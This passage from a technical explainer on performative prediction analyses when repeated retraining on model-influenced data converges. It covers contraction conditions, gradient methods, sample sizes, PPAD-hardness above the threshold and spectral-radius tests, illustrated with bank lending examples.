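and they approach 2, the one value for which θ = 1 + 0.5θ. Each retraining halves the distance to 2 exactly, so the theorem's bound is the true error in this loop. After ten retrainings the model is 1.998, and the error has fallen from 2 to about 0.002.

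In general, cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 takes at most ln(1,000)/ln(1/ρ) retrainings, rounded up.

| ρ | Retrainings for a thousandfold cut | Time at one per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 months |
| 0.9 | 66 | 5½ years |
| 0.99 | 688 | 57 years |

Perdomo and colleagues give the slightly larger but simpler bound ln(1,000)/(1 − ρ), which is about 14 retrainings for ρ = 0.5 and 691 for ρ = 0.99. They conclude that a model needs only a few retrainings if the data are insensitive enough, which is fair for ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.99 the theorem still guarantees convergence, but a bank that retrains monthly would probably see its customers and the economy change many times before retraining converged.

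A poor starting model costs little by comparison. At ρ = 0.5, starting a thousand times farther away adds ten retrainings.

Slow convergence can also mislead a bank about whether it has finished. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, so in practice one stops when the updates fall below some threshold. The sum in Banach's theorem gives the error that may remain:

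‖θₜ − θ*‖ ≤ ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖/(1 − ρ).

If retraining moves the model by 0.01, the model was at most 0.02 from the stable point before the update when ρ = 0.5, but may have been as far as 1 away when ρ = 0.99.

Retraining converges faster when some of the training data are unaffected by the model. If a share α of the records comes from such a source, the same change in the model shifts the whole dataset only 1 − α times as much. The contraction factor then falls from ρ to (1 − α)ρ, as in *Partially Performative Prediction*. A bank with ρ = 1.6 on its own borrowers could reduce the factor to 0.8 by drawing half its records from lenders that ignore its scores. Its models would then converge to the best fit for the mixture, which may not be the best fit for its own borrowers.

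### One gradient step per deployment

Full retraining finds the exact minimizer each time. A cheaper procedure takes a single step downhill on the current data and deploys the result:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η·E[∇ℓ(z; θₜ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ),

where η is the step size. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to the same stable point, but under a stricter condition,

ε < γ / ((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)).

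With the loss ½(y − θ)², for which β = γ = 1, the limit on ε is 0.2 at the largest step size the theorem allows and rises toward 0.5 as the steps get smaller. The limit for full retraining is 1. Perdomo and colleagues did not know whether this gap was a real difference between the two procedures or came from their analysis.

Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, proved that gradient steps converge whenever ε < γ/β, if the steps are small enough and the stable point is not on the edge of the allowed region. In their analysis, β must bound both kinds of smoothness. They also gave an example in which no choice of step sizes gives convergence when ε ≥ γ/β, so this limit cannot be improved in general. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao reached the same limit for problems with constraints, where the stable point may be on the edge.

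Drusvyatskiy and Xiao's explanation is that the gradient on the current data points in nearly the right direction. If the bank could compute its gradient on the stable point's data, D(θ*), following this ideal gradient would be an ordinary training problem with fixed data. The gradient on the current data differs from the ideal one by at most εβ‖θ − θ*‖, while strong convexity makes the ideal gradient at least γ‖θ − θ*‖ long. The error is therefore at most ρ times the length of the ideal gradient, so the angle between the two gradients is at most 30° for ρ = 0.5 and 82° for ρ = 0.99. The angle is always less than 90° when ρ < 1, so a small enough step always makes progress. The error also shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, so the steps converge to the stable point itself rather than somewhere near it.

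A bank that wants few deployments should still prefer full retraining. For the loop with limit 2, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' formula gives a step size of 0.2. Each step then removes a tenth of the remaining error, so reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 takes 66 deployments, compared with 10 for full retraining.

The same reasoning covers several other standard training algorithms, including some that clip large gradients or average past ones. For accelerated methods, which use momentum to converge faster, Drusvyatskiy and Xiao's guarantee requires ρ to be below roughly κ^(−1/4), where κ is the ratio of the average loss's largest curvature to its smallest. If κ is 10,000, ρ must be below about 0.1.

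### Learning from samples

So far we have assumed that the bank knows D(θ) exactly after each deployment, but in practice it sees only a finite sample. Perdomo and colleagues required a sample large enough that its distribution is within εδ of D(θ) in Wasserstein distance, where δ is the error allowed in the final model. While the model is more than δ from the stable point, sampling adds at most as much error as the feedback does, so the contraction factor at most doubles, to 2ρ. The guarantee therefore requires ρ < ½. Once the model is within δ of the stable point, it stays there with high probability.

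The required sample size grows like (1/(εδ))ᵐ, where m is the number of coordinates in a data point. Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation has ten features and one outcome, so m = 11, and halving the allowed error multiplies the bound by 2,048. No bank could meet this requirement for long, but it is mostly a result of the method of proof. The proof requires the sample to be close to the population in Wasserstein distance, and so to resemble it in every respect that the distance measures, whereas training only needs the average gradient to be about right.

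Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided the exponential growth by working with gradients directly. They studied *stochastic gradient descent*, which updates the model using the gradient at one data point at a time. Besides the usual premises, they assumed that the average squared length of these gradients is bounded, with a bound that may grow as the model moves away from the current best fit. If the bank deploys the new model after every data point, the expected squared distance to the stable point falls in proportion to 1/k after k points, for any ρ < 1. Stochastic gradient descent on fixed data has the same rate, but feedback changes the constant by replacing γ with γ − εβ. Since γ − εβ = γ(1 − ρ), at ρ = 0.9 the method behaves as if the loss had a tenth of its curvature.

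Deploying after every data point is unrealistic for a bank because it would have to change its terms after each loan. This schedule also assumes that the next data point already reflects the new model, although a default may take years to appear. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore also analyzed a slower schedule, *lazy deploy*, in which the bank makes about k^α updates on data from its k-th model before deploying the next one. Each round then approximates a full retraining, and longer rounds approximate it more closely. The table gives the resulting growth rates for an expected squared error of 0.0001, omitting constants.

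| Data points between deployments | Deployments | Data points in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| About k² | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| About k⁴ | 10 | 100,000 |

Longer rounds need fewer deployments, and they use less data than moderately long ones. There is a minimum number of deployments, however, because even perfect retraining shrinks the error by only a factor of ρ per deployment. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes 7 deployments at ρ = 0.5 but 44 at ρ = 0.9, so the last row is unattainable at ρ = 0.9. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao's modified algorithms come close to this minimum. Their number of deployments grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy, and the total amount of data stays about as low as when deploying every time.

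The better schedule depends on how strong the feedback is. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated a quantity with mean 10 + εθ and a small random spread. Deploying after every data point did better when ε was small, and waiting between deployments did better when ε was close to 1. This agrees with their theory, in which the factor 1 − ρ slows every update under frequent deployment. With waiting, the data don't shift between deployments, so the model learns at its normal speed. Waiting also corrects a bad starting model sooner.

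### Sampling error near the threshold

Near ρ = 1, small errors in the data turn into large errors in the stable point. Suppose a bank forecasts a default rate with a single number θ, chosen to minimize squared error. Deploying θ produces a default rate of 0.10 + 0.8θ in one population and 0.11 + 0.8θ in another. For any θ, the two rates differ by one percentage point, but the stable points are 0.10/0.2 = 50% and 0.11/0.2 = 55%, five points apart.

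*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* uses a pair of populations like this to prove a limit on every learning method. Its L is the sensitivity measured in total variation distance, which equals the Wasserstein distance for a single yes-or-no outcome, so here L = ρ = 0.8. A gap of s in the data becomes a gap of s/(1 − L) between the stable points. Since the smallest gap detectable from n observations is about 1/√n, every method has a worst-case error of at least order 1/((1 − L)√n). Keeping the error fixed requires about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as without feedback. That is 4 times as much at L = 0.5, about 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9.

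The error here is the amount by which coverage, the probability that the paper's prediction sets contain the true outcome, falls below its target at the stable point. In simulations with L between 0 and 0.7, the sample size needed to keep this shortfall under two percentage points was close to 107/(1 − L)² + 97. The requirement rises about sixfold, from about 200 observations at L = 0 to 1,300 at L = 0.7. The factor of 11 overstates the increase at this error tolerance because part of the sample size does not depend on feedback.

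Amplification also depends on the direction of the feedback, which L does not measure. If the default rates were 0.10 − 0.8θ and 0.11 − 0.8θ, so that a high forecast prevented defaults, the stable points would be 5.6% and 6.1%. A one-point gap in the data would shrink to about half a point. The factor 1/(1 − L) is a worst case that only self-fulfilling forecasts reach.

Sampling errors add up over rounds of retraining in the same way. If each round's sample throws the new model off by up to e, the next round passes on a fraction ρ of that error and adds its own. The total is at most e(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = e/(1 − ρ), which at ρ = 0.9 could be ten times the error of a single round. Independent errors partly cancel, so in a one-parameter loop like those above the typical error is e/√(1 − ρ²), or 2.3e at the same ρ. But a loop near the threshold also needs many rounds, so a fixed supply of data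 leaves little for each round.

The conformal paper discards the models from an initial settling period and averages the rest. For smooth and strongly convex losses, this reduces the error to order 1/((1 − ρ)√n), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the unavoidable error when β and γ are similar. Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy (2022), in *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, studied the average of all the models that stochastic gradient descent produces. The error of this average is approximately normal in the long run, with a covariance that separates the effect of noisy gradients from the effect of the shifting data. They also proved that the average is optimal in a local worst-case sense. For a noisy version of the loop θ → 1 + εθ, in which outcomes have variance σ², the variance of the average is about σ²/((1 − ε)²n), so the factor of 1/(1 − ε)² remains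 even with the best use of the data.

### The distance from the stable point to the optimum

Perdomo and colleagues' other main result concerns the quality of the stable point. Let L_z be the largest change in the loss per unit of change in a data point. If the loss is strongly convex and the distribution map is ε-sensitive, then every stable point is within

2L_z·ε/γ

of every performative optimum. The proof weighs a loss against a gain. Let d be the distance between the two models. On the stable point's data, switching to the optimum raises the average loss by at least (γ/2)d², because the stable point is the best fit there. Deploying the optimum then moves the data by at most εd, which can lower its loss by at most L_z·εd. The optimum must do at least as well overall, so (γ/2)d² ≤ L_z·εd, and hence d ≤ 2L_z·ε/γ.

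In the coin example with ε = 0.1, γ is 2. Only the outcome responds to the model, and changing the outcome from 0 to 1 changes the loss by at most 1 as long as θ is between 0 and ½. The bound is therefore 0.1, and the true distance is 0.028. In some loops the true distance is zero even though the bound is positive. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a service that forecasts travel times, where a forecast of a short trip attracts drivers and makes the trip longer. Its stable forecast is exactly right in both sun and rain, so no other model can have a lower loss.

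The bound does not require ρ < 1, so it cannot show whether retraining will reach the stable point. The bound can also be large when ρ < 1, because L_z does not appear in ρ. This matters when the institution cares about the outcome as well as the accuracy of its forecast. Suppose the outcome is 1 + 0.5θ, as in the earlier loop, θ ranges from 0 to 2, and each unit of the outcome adds 1 to the institution's loss, which is then ½(y − θ)² + y. The added term does not contain θ, so it does not affect refitting, and retraining still halves the distance to 2 each time. At 2 the forecast is perfect and the loss is 2. Deploying 0 instead would give an outcome of 1, a forecast error of 1, and a loss of 1.5, which is the lowest in the range. As in the example from Miller and colleagues, the stable point is the worst model in the range and the bound, here 3, is too large to rule out any model.

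## What happens when the condition fails

When ρ is 1 or more, retraining may fail to converge. The loop may have no stable point. It may have one that retraining moves away from but a different method can find. Or it may have one that no known method finds in a reasonable time. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A loop with one parameter shows the difference between failing to converge and having no stable point. In the earlier loop, deploying a forecast θ made the outcome 1 + 0.5θ. With any number a in place of 0.5, refitting takes θ to 1 + aθ, so ρ is the absolute value of a. The table shows the results of retraining from θ = 0, both when θ can be any number and when the bank allows only values from −10 to 10.

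| a | Stable points, any θ | Retraining, any θ | Stable points, −10 to 10 | Retraining, −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Converges to 2 | 2 | Converges to 2 |
| 1 | None | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | 10 | Reaches 10 |
| 2 | −1 | 0, 1, 3, 7, … | −10, −1 and 10 | Reaches 10 |
| −1 | ½ | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | ½ | 0, 1, 0, 1, … |
| −2 | ⅓ | 0, 1, −1, 3, −5, … | ⅓ | Ends up alternating between 10 and −10 |

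Perdomo and colleagues used this loop, with positive a and no limits on θ, as their counterexample for ε ≥ γ/β. At a = 1, a stable point would have to satisfy θ = 1 + θ, which is impossible. At a = 2, the model −1 is stable, but each refit doubles the distance to it, so retraining diverges from any other start. The row for a = −1 is a shifted version of an example from Anagnostides and colleagues, which has one stable point, but retraining from any other start alternates forever between two models on either side of it.

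Limits on θ can create stable points, but this kind of stability is little evidence that the forecasts are good. With a = 2 and θ capped at 10, a bank that deploys 10 sees an outcome of 21. The closest forecast it can make is still 10, so retraining stops there, with an error of 11. A bank whose parameters settle at the edge of their allowed range should check whether they would keep moving without the limit.

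### Removing one premise at a time

Perdomo and colleagues also gave examples in which a different premise of the theorem fails.

Sensitivity is infinite in the earlier step response, where the outcome drops from 1 to 0 once the guess reaches ½. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1, and each guess is wrong by 1, the largest possible error. The performative optimum, ½, is wrong by only ½. No guess is stable because the outcome jumps. If the outcome instead falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the guess rises from 0.45 to 0.55, a guess of ½ produces an outcome of ½ and is stable. But the sensitivity is then 10, and retraining from 0 still alternates between 0 and 1.

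The example without strong convexity has outcome y = εθ, loss βyθ, and θ between −1 and 1. On the data from a deployed θ, a candidate φ has an average loss of εβθφ, which is linear in φ. If θ is positive, the loss increases with φ, so the best candidate is −1. Once −1 is deployed, the loss decreases with φ, so the next best candidate is 1. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 from any start except 0, however small ε is, because a smaller ε flattens the line but leaves its lowest point at the end of the range. The performative risk is εβθ², so the stable model, 0, is also the performative optimum, and −1 and 1 are the two worst models in the range. Even a bank that started at 0 might not stay there, because every candidate has the same loss on that model's data and the refit could return any of them.

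Adding (γ/2)θ² to the loss gives it curvature. The best fit becomes −(εβ/γ)θ, or the nearest end of the range if that value lies outside it, and retraining converges whenever ρ is below 1.

The example without smoothness is more elaborate. The outcome is again εθ, and the loss is

C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)².

Take ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and C = 40. Deploying θ = 2 gives y = 0.2. Because C is large, refitting pushes yθ down to −1, which requires a θ of −5 or lower. The other term in the loss selects −5 because it is the value in that range closest to 1. Deploying θ = −5 gives y = −0.5. Now yθ reaches −1 when θ is 2 or higher, so refitting returns 2, and retraining alternates between 2 and −5.

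The loss gradient jumps where yθ = −1, which makes β infinite, but retraining would fail to converge in this example even without the jump. Away from the jump, the gradient changes by 40 per unit of y, so the ratio would be 0.1 × 40/1 = 4, and retraining would diverge instead of cycling.

The simpler loss ½(θ + s)² isolates the effect of a jump. Here s is 1 if y is positive, −1 if y is negative and 0 if y is zero, so the best fit is θ = −s. With y = εθ, retraining alternates between −1 and 1 at any positive ε, because an arbitrarily small change in y can reverse s. A bank could create this kind of jump by reducing a continuous measurement to "above" or "below" a cut-off before training.

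### What "necessary" and "tight" mean

Perdomo and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary and sufficient, and their theorem as tight. These descriptions apply to the whole class of loops with given constants. For any value of ρ from 1 upward, some loop with that value fails to converge, so no theorem with the same premises can guarantee convergence for every loop with ρ below, for example, 1.1.

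A loop above the threshold can still converge. The earlier example with one rescaled parameter had a ρ of 50, and each retraining still halved its error. Strong convexity is also necessary for the general guarantee, but a particular loop may converge without it. If a bank calculates ρ = 3, the theorem does not cover its loop. Whether the loop settles depends on details that ρ leaves out, such as the direction of the feedback.

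"Tight" can also refer to the rate. The theorem says that each retraining shrinks the error by at least a factor of ρ, and Khorsandi and colleagues proved that no better factor is possible in general. Their example uses the loss

(γ/2)‖θ − (β/γ)z‖²,

with z drawn from a normal distribution with mean εθ and fixed variance. The gradient is γθ − βz, so the strong convexity is γ and the smoothness in the data is β. The best fit is β/γ times the mean of z, or ρθ. After t retrainings the model is exactly ρᵗθ₀, which equals the theorem's bound. Since the example works for any ε, β and γ, a faster guarantee would need some further fact about the loop. Khorsandi and colleagues proved a corresponding limit for their condition based on predictions, √ε·M/γ < 1. Both results concern retraining on the latest data only, and methods that also reuse older data can do better on some problems.

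At the threshold ρ = 1, ρ doesn't determine how many stable points there are. In Khorsandi and colleagues' example, every θ maps to itself, so every model is stable. In the table above, the loop with a = 1 has no stable point when θ is unlimited, while the loop with a = −1 has exactly one.

### Finding a stable point that retraining misses

Convex losses and suitable limits on the parameters guarantee a stable point at any finite sensitivity. To prove this, Perdomo and colleagues considered, for each deployed model, the set of all models that best fit the data resulting from its deployment. Because the loss is convex, any model between two best fits is also a best fit. Because the loss is continuous and the sensitivity is finite, the set cannot suddenly move elsewhere when the deployed model changes slightly. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some model belongs to its own set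 of best fits and is therefore stable.

With one parameter and a unique best fit, retraining can be drawn as a line on a square plot of each refitted value against the value before it. An unbroken line across the square must meet the diagonal, so at least one model is left unchanged by retraining. This does not show that retraining will reach that model. If the line is steeper than the diagonal where they cross, refitting a model near the crossing moves it farther away.

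A bank whose model has one parameter can still find the crossing by bisection. In the loop with outcome 1 − 2θ, plain retraining moves away from the stable point, which is ⅓. Deploying 0 gives a higher refit, 1, and deploying 1 gives a lower refit, −1, so the line must cross the diagonal between 0 and 1. Deploying ½ gives a refit of 0, which is lower, so the crossing is between 0 and ½. Each further deployment halves the interval, and twelve deployments in all locate the stable point to within 0.001.

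Bisection works with one parameter because we only need to search on the side of the current value where the refit falls. With many parameters, the refit may raise some and lower others, and when ρ is above 1, moving toward the refit may not bring the model closer to a stable point.

### When finding the point is hard for any method

Anagnostides and colleagues asked whether retraining fails above the threshold because it is a poor method or because the problem itself is hard. They proved that the problem is *PPAD-hard* even when ρ is only slightly above 1.

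PPAD is a class of search problems that Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994. Every problem in it has a solution, but the solution may be hard to find. The defining problem involves a huge network of one-way links. Each node has at most one link in and one link out, so the network consists of separate paths and closed loops. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of some path. The given path must end somewhere, but it may pass through exponentially many nodes first, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

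A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in PPAD. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. One problem in PPAD is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. PPAD-hardness is strong evidence, but not proof, that a problem has no fast method. Every problem in PPAD would have a fast method if P equaled NP, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed as an unsolved question in late November.

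Since computers work to finite precision, the result concerns approximately stable points. A model θ is stable up to a tolerance δ if every allowed model φ satisfies

(φ − θ)·E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] ≥ −δ, with z drawn from D(θ).

For a convex loss, this implies that refitting on the model's own data can lower the average loss by at most δ.

The proof turns known hard problems into retraining loops. Suppose the task is to find a θ with T(θ) = θ, where T is a continuous map from a convex set to itself. Let the loss be ½‖θ − z‖², and let deploying θ always produce the single data point z = T(θ). The best fit is then T(θ), so the stable points of the loop are exactly the solutions of T(θ) = θ. In this loop β = γ = 1, and ρ equals the sensitivity of T, which may be large.

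To bring ρ close to 1, let the data point move only a fraction s of the way from θ to T(θ):

z = (1 − s)θ + sT(θ).

The stable points do not change, because z = θ exactly when T(θ) = θ. But if T has sensitivity K, the new loop has a ρ of at most 1 − s + sK, which is 1.09 when K = 10 and s = 0.01. The gap between θ and its refit is also multiplied by s. To solve the original problem to within a given tolerance, a method must therefore find a stable point of the new loop to within s times that tolerance, which is why the tolerance appears in the hardness result.

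### A linear response is enough

The loop can be hard even if the data respond linearly to the parameters. Let there be d parameters, each between 0 and 1, and let A be a matrix in which the absolute values of the entries add up to at most 1 in every row and every column. The task is to find a θ such that every allowed φ satisfies

(φ − θ)·(Aθ + b) ≥ −0.0147.

Earlier work had shown that this problem is PPAD-hard. The limits on the parameters make it hard, since without them, solving Aθ + b = 0 takes only ordinary linear algebra. In an exact solution, a component of Aθ + b must be zero if its parameter is strictly between 0 and 1, but it can be positive if the parameter is 0 and negative if the parameter is 1. If we knew which parameters were at which limit, we could solve for the rest. Each parameter can be at 0, at 1 or in between, so 20 parameters have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible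 combinations.

Anagnostides and colleagues encode this problem with the same quadratic loss and the data point

z = θ − s(Aθ + b).

The gradient of the loss at the deployed model is θ − z = s(Aθ + b). A model that is stable up to δ in this loop therefore solves the original problem up to δ/s, and choosing s = δ/0.0147 gives the required accuracy. Changing θ by one unit moves z by at most 1 + s units, so

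ρ ≤ 1 + δ/0.0147.

At a tolerance of 0.0147, the hard class consists of loops with ρ up to 2. At a tolerance of 0.00015, the class is hard even if it includes only loops with ρ up to about 1.01.

Box-shaped limits are convenient for this proof, but the problem is also hard with other shapes. Anagnostides and colleagues proved PPAD-hardness arbitrarily close to ρ = 1 for any bounded convex region with some interior, such as a ball, using responses that need not be linear. This holds even with two parameters, but the tolerance must then be exponentially small, because with a moderate tolerance a bank could try a grid of models.

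They also proved a limit that does not rest on any unproved conjecture. If a method can learn about the loop only by choosing a model and seeing that model's refit, the number of refits it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even at a fixed tolerance and with ρ not far above 1. The proof uses a 1989 theorem on fixed points by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis. This limit may be the more relevant one for a bank, since each refit requires deploying a model and waiting for borrowers to repay or default.

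The linear loops need far fewer deployments. If a bank knows that the average data respond linearly to d parameters, then d + 1 well-chosen deployments reveal the whole response. Finding the stable point then requires no further deployments, but the computation is still PPAD-hard.

### Just above the threshold

At ρ = 1 itself the problem is still tractable, provided that the allowed region is bounded. Refitting then never moves two models farther apart, and it leaves a stable point θ* where it is. So the refit of any model θ is at least as close to θ* as θ was. That is possible only if θ* lies on the same side of θ as the refit, or more precisely if

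(θ* − θ)·(G(θ) − θ) ≥ 0.

Each refit therefore rules out all the models behind θ, much as in bisection. The *ellipsoid method*, a standard algorithm, encloses the remaining region in an ellipsoid, tries its center, and repeats. Its running time is polynomial in the number of parameters and logarithmic in 1/δ. It does not depend on how close ρ is to 1, whereas the number of plain retrainings grows like 1/(1 − ρ). In the loop with a = −1, where plain retraining goes 0, 1, 0, 1, every refit moves toward the stable point at ½ but overshoots it.

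Anagnostides and colleagues extended this approach to values of ρ very slightly above 1. A 2025 algorithm by Diakonikolas covers a wider range but takes longer to reach high accuracy. The table compares the results at a tolerance of 0.01, omitting constants in the second and third rows.

| Loops with ρ up to | For δ = 0.01 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Time grows with log(1/δ) |
| 1 + δ⁴ | 1.00000001 | Time grows with log(1/δ) |
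| 1 + δ | 1.01 | Time grows as a power of 1/δ |
| 1 + δ/0.0147 | 1.68 | PPAD-hard |

Anagnostides and colleagues call this a sharp transition because the last two limits both exceed 1 by an amount proportional to δ. But the constants matter in practice, because Diakonikolas's limit is closer to 1 when the allowed region is larger, and the diagonal of a box with sides of length 1 gets longer as the number of parameters grows. That leaves a range of ρ whose difficulty is still unknown.

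The transition also depends on how accurate the answer must be. When ρ is below 1, greater accuracy takes only a few more retrainings, at least when ρ is not too close to 1. Among loops with ρ up to 1.01, Diakonikolas's algorithm may be able to reach a tolerance of 0.01, but the problem is PPAD-hard at a tolerance of 0.0001. A bank that would accept a roughly stable model can therefore tolerate a ρ further above 1 than a bank that needs a more precise answer.

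The positive result at ρ = 1 depends on measuring the difference between models by straight-line distance. If we instead measure it by the largest change in any single parameter, a map can bring every pair of models closer together and still have a fixed point that is hard to compute to high precision. Anagnostides and colleagues show that a fast method for finding the fixed points of all such maps would settle a long-standing open problem about a class of games of chance.

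All these hardness results are about the worst case, and the proofs build loops to encode difficult problems. The results also concern finding a single model; a random choice among several models can be stable in a weaker sense and much easier to compute. Loops that arise from people's responses may have more structure. In the strategic classification game of Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, where applicants alter their features at a cost, nobody knows how hard it is to find a stable point. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect it may be easier than the general problem. They proved PPAD-hardness for a version where the institution chooses from a fixed list of classifiers and its choice also sets the cost of altering features, for instance through audits and penalties.

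## What decides whether a particular loop settles

A loop with ρ of 1 or more may still settle, because ρ doesn't measure which parameters a shift in the data affects or whether it pushes them up or down. An analyst who knows both for a particular loop can often determine whether it will settle, even when ρ is 1 or more.

### Spectral radius and norm

The simplest case is a loop in which retraining is linear,

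G(θ) = c + Bθ,

where c is a fixed vector and B is a square matrix. This happens, for example, when the loss is ½‖θ − z‖² and deploying θ produces data with mean c + Bθ and a fixed spread. A stable point satisfies θ* = c + Bθ*. Subtracting this from the formula shows that each retraining multiplies the error, θ − θ*, by B, so t retrainings multiply it by Bᵗ.

An eigenvector of B is a direction in which B only stretches or shrinks a vector, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. An error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5 halves at each retraining, while an error along one with eigenvalue 1.2 grows by 20%. The *spectral radius*, r(B), is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, real or complex. Hardt notes that with finitely many parameters, retraining converges from every starting point if and only if r(B) is below 1.

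The ratio ρ uses the norm of B instead. In this loop β = γ = 1 and ε is the norm, the most that B can stretch any vector in a single retraining. The spectral radius gives the growth per retraining in the long run. It never exceeds the norm, but it can be far smaller. Take two parameters that retraining updates as follows:

new θ₁ = c₁ + 0.5θ₁ + 3θ₂

new θ₂ = c₂ + 0.5θ₂

The rows of B are (0.5, 3) and (0, 0.5). Its norm is about 3.08, so ρ is about three times the threshold, but both eigenvalues are 0.5, so retraining converges from every starting point. The table shows retraining for a model that starts with an error of 1 in θ₂ and none in θ₁.

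| Retrainings | Error in θ₁ | Error in θ₂ | Length of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.04 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.125 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.06 |

A bank that saw only the first three rows would probably conclude that its loop was unstable. The error triples at first because θ₂ has a large effect on the refit of θ₁. It then dies out because θ₁ has no effect on the refit of θ₂, so nothing replenishes the error in θ₂. Even a weak effect of θ₁ on the refit of θ₂ would change the outcome. If θ₁ entered the second line with a coefficient of 0.1, the eigenvalues would be about 1.05 and −0.05, and retraining would diverge from almost every starting point, even though the norm would rise only from 3.081 to 3.084.

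The spectral radius also does not depend on units. If the bank measures θ₁ in hundreds, the 3 becomes 0.03 and the norm of the retraining map falls to 0.52, while the eigenvalues stay at 0.5. Whenever r(B) is below 1, some way of measuring distance makes G a contraction. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, use such a weighted distance to prove convergence for several learners that retrain at once. They also simulate a loop that moves away from its stable point before converging, and caution that the spectral radius describes only the long run.

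Temporary growth matters more when the data are noisy, because every round brings a new error for the loop to amplify. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, proved that in large samples the covariance V of the model's error follows

new V = J V Jᵀ + Σ,

where Σ is the covariance that one round's sampling adds, and J is the derivative of G, which in a linear loop is B. Suppose each round adds independent errors with standard deviation σ to both parameters. After many rounds, the formula gives θ₁ a standard deviation of about 5.3σ. If θ₂ had no effect on θ₁, it would be 1.15σ, even though the spectral radius would be the same.

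### A local test for smooth loops

Most loops are not linear, but a smooth one is nearly linear close to a stable point θ*. A small error e there becomes approximately Je after one retraining, where J is the matrix of derivatives of G at θ*. If r(J) is below 1, retraining converges to θ* from any start close enough to it. If r(J) is above 1, retraining from almost every nearby start moves away from θ*. If r(J) is exactly 1, the derivatives alone do not determine whether retraining converges.

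To find J, let g(φ, θ) be the average gradient of the loss at a candidate φ, on data from a deployed model θ. A refit that is not at the edge of the allowed region has zero average gradient, so

g(G(θ), θ) = 0 for every θ.

Changing θ affects the left-hand side twice, because it moves the refit and because it shifts the data. The two effects must cancel. At the stable point this gives

HJ + S = 0, and so J = −H⁻¹S.

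H, the derivative of g with respect to the candidate, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, with the data held at D(θ*). S is the derivative of g with respect to the deployed model, with the candidate held at θ*. It measures how the shift in the data changes the gradient of the loss, including the direction of that change. Gao and colleagues derive the same formula for the derivative of G at any deployed model.

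The constants in ρ bound these two matrices. The curvature in H is at least γ and the norm of S is at most εβ, so r(J) ≤ ‖J‖ ≤ ρ. A loop that satisfies the theorem's condition therefore also passes the local test. The local test needs much more information, since the bank has to know the stable point and how its data respond there. Passing it also doesn't show whether the loop settles from a distant start.

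J can be very small, as in a simulation of a lender by Gao and colleagues. The lender's model has one parameter, θ, which multiplies a risk score between 0 and 1 to give a predicted chance of default. Raising θ raises interest rates and drives away safer borrowers, but it leaves the default risk at each score unchanged. The loss includes a penalty of ½θ². In the version with mild feedback, the stable point is near θ = 0.05, where H is about 1.10 and S is about −0.009. J is therefore about 0.008, and each retraining removes more than 99% of a small error. Because so little error carries over, confidence intervals that ignored the errors inherited from earlier rounds did almost as well as intervals that included them. In another simulation, with stronger feedback, ignoring these errors produced intervals that were too narrow.

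Gao and colleagues estimate J by deploying slightly altered models as well as the current one, changing one parameter at a time. They use the resulting data to fit a model of how the data's density varies with the parameters. If the alteration is too small, sampling noise hides the response, but if it is too large, the estimate averages over models that are not very close to the current one. The method also needs a density model flexible enough to contain the true response. With ten parameters, each round requires ten altered models, which would hardly be practical for a bank unless it used each one for a small share of its applicants.

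### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating feedback

The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a medical example of self-fulfilling feedback. A hospital gives a patient supportive treatment instead of life-saving care because the patient is predicted to die, and the patient then dies. Feedback is self-defeating when, for example, people act on a warning and prevent the predicted outcome. With one parameter, J is positive for self-fulfilling feedback and negative for self-defeating feedback.

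Full retraining converges near the stable point whenever J is between −1 and 1, so the sign affects only the path. The sign becomes decisive when the feedback is strong and the bank takes gradient steps. Let the loss be ½(y − θ)² and let deploying θ produce the outcome y = 4 − 3θ. The stable point is 1, and full retraining from 0 gives 4, −8, 28 and so on. A gradient step of size η gives

θ − η(θ − y) = θ − η(4θ − 4),

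which multiplies the distance to 1 by 1 − 4η. Any positive step size under 0.5 therefore converges. At η = 0.1, the models are 0, 0.4, 0.64, 0.784 and so on. At η = 0.25, the first step reaches 1 exactly. Full retraining fails in this loop only because it overshoots.

With y = 4 + 3θ, the stable point is −2, and a gradient step multiplies the model's distance from it by 1 + 2η. That factor exceeds 1 for every positive step size, so smaller steps only make the model move away more slowly. The two loops have the same ε and the same ρ of 3. We said earlier that no choice of step sizes works in some loops with ρ of 1 or more. A loop with one parameter can be one of these only if it is self-fulfilling.

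With several parameters, a gradient step multiplies a small error by I − η(H + S), where I is the identity matrix. Small enough steps that start near the stable point converge to it if every eigenvalue of H + S has a positive real part. If H is the identity, every eigenvalue of J must have a real part below 1, with no lower limit.

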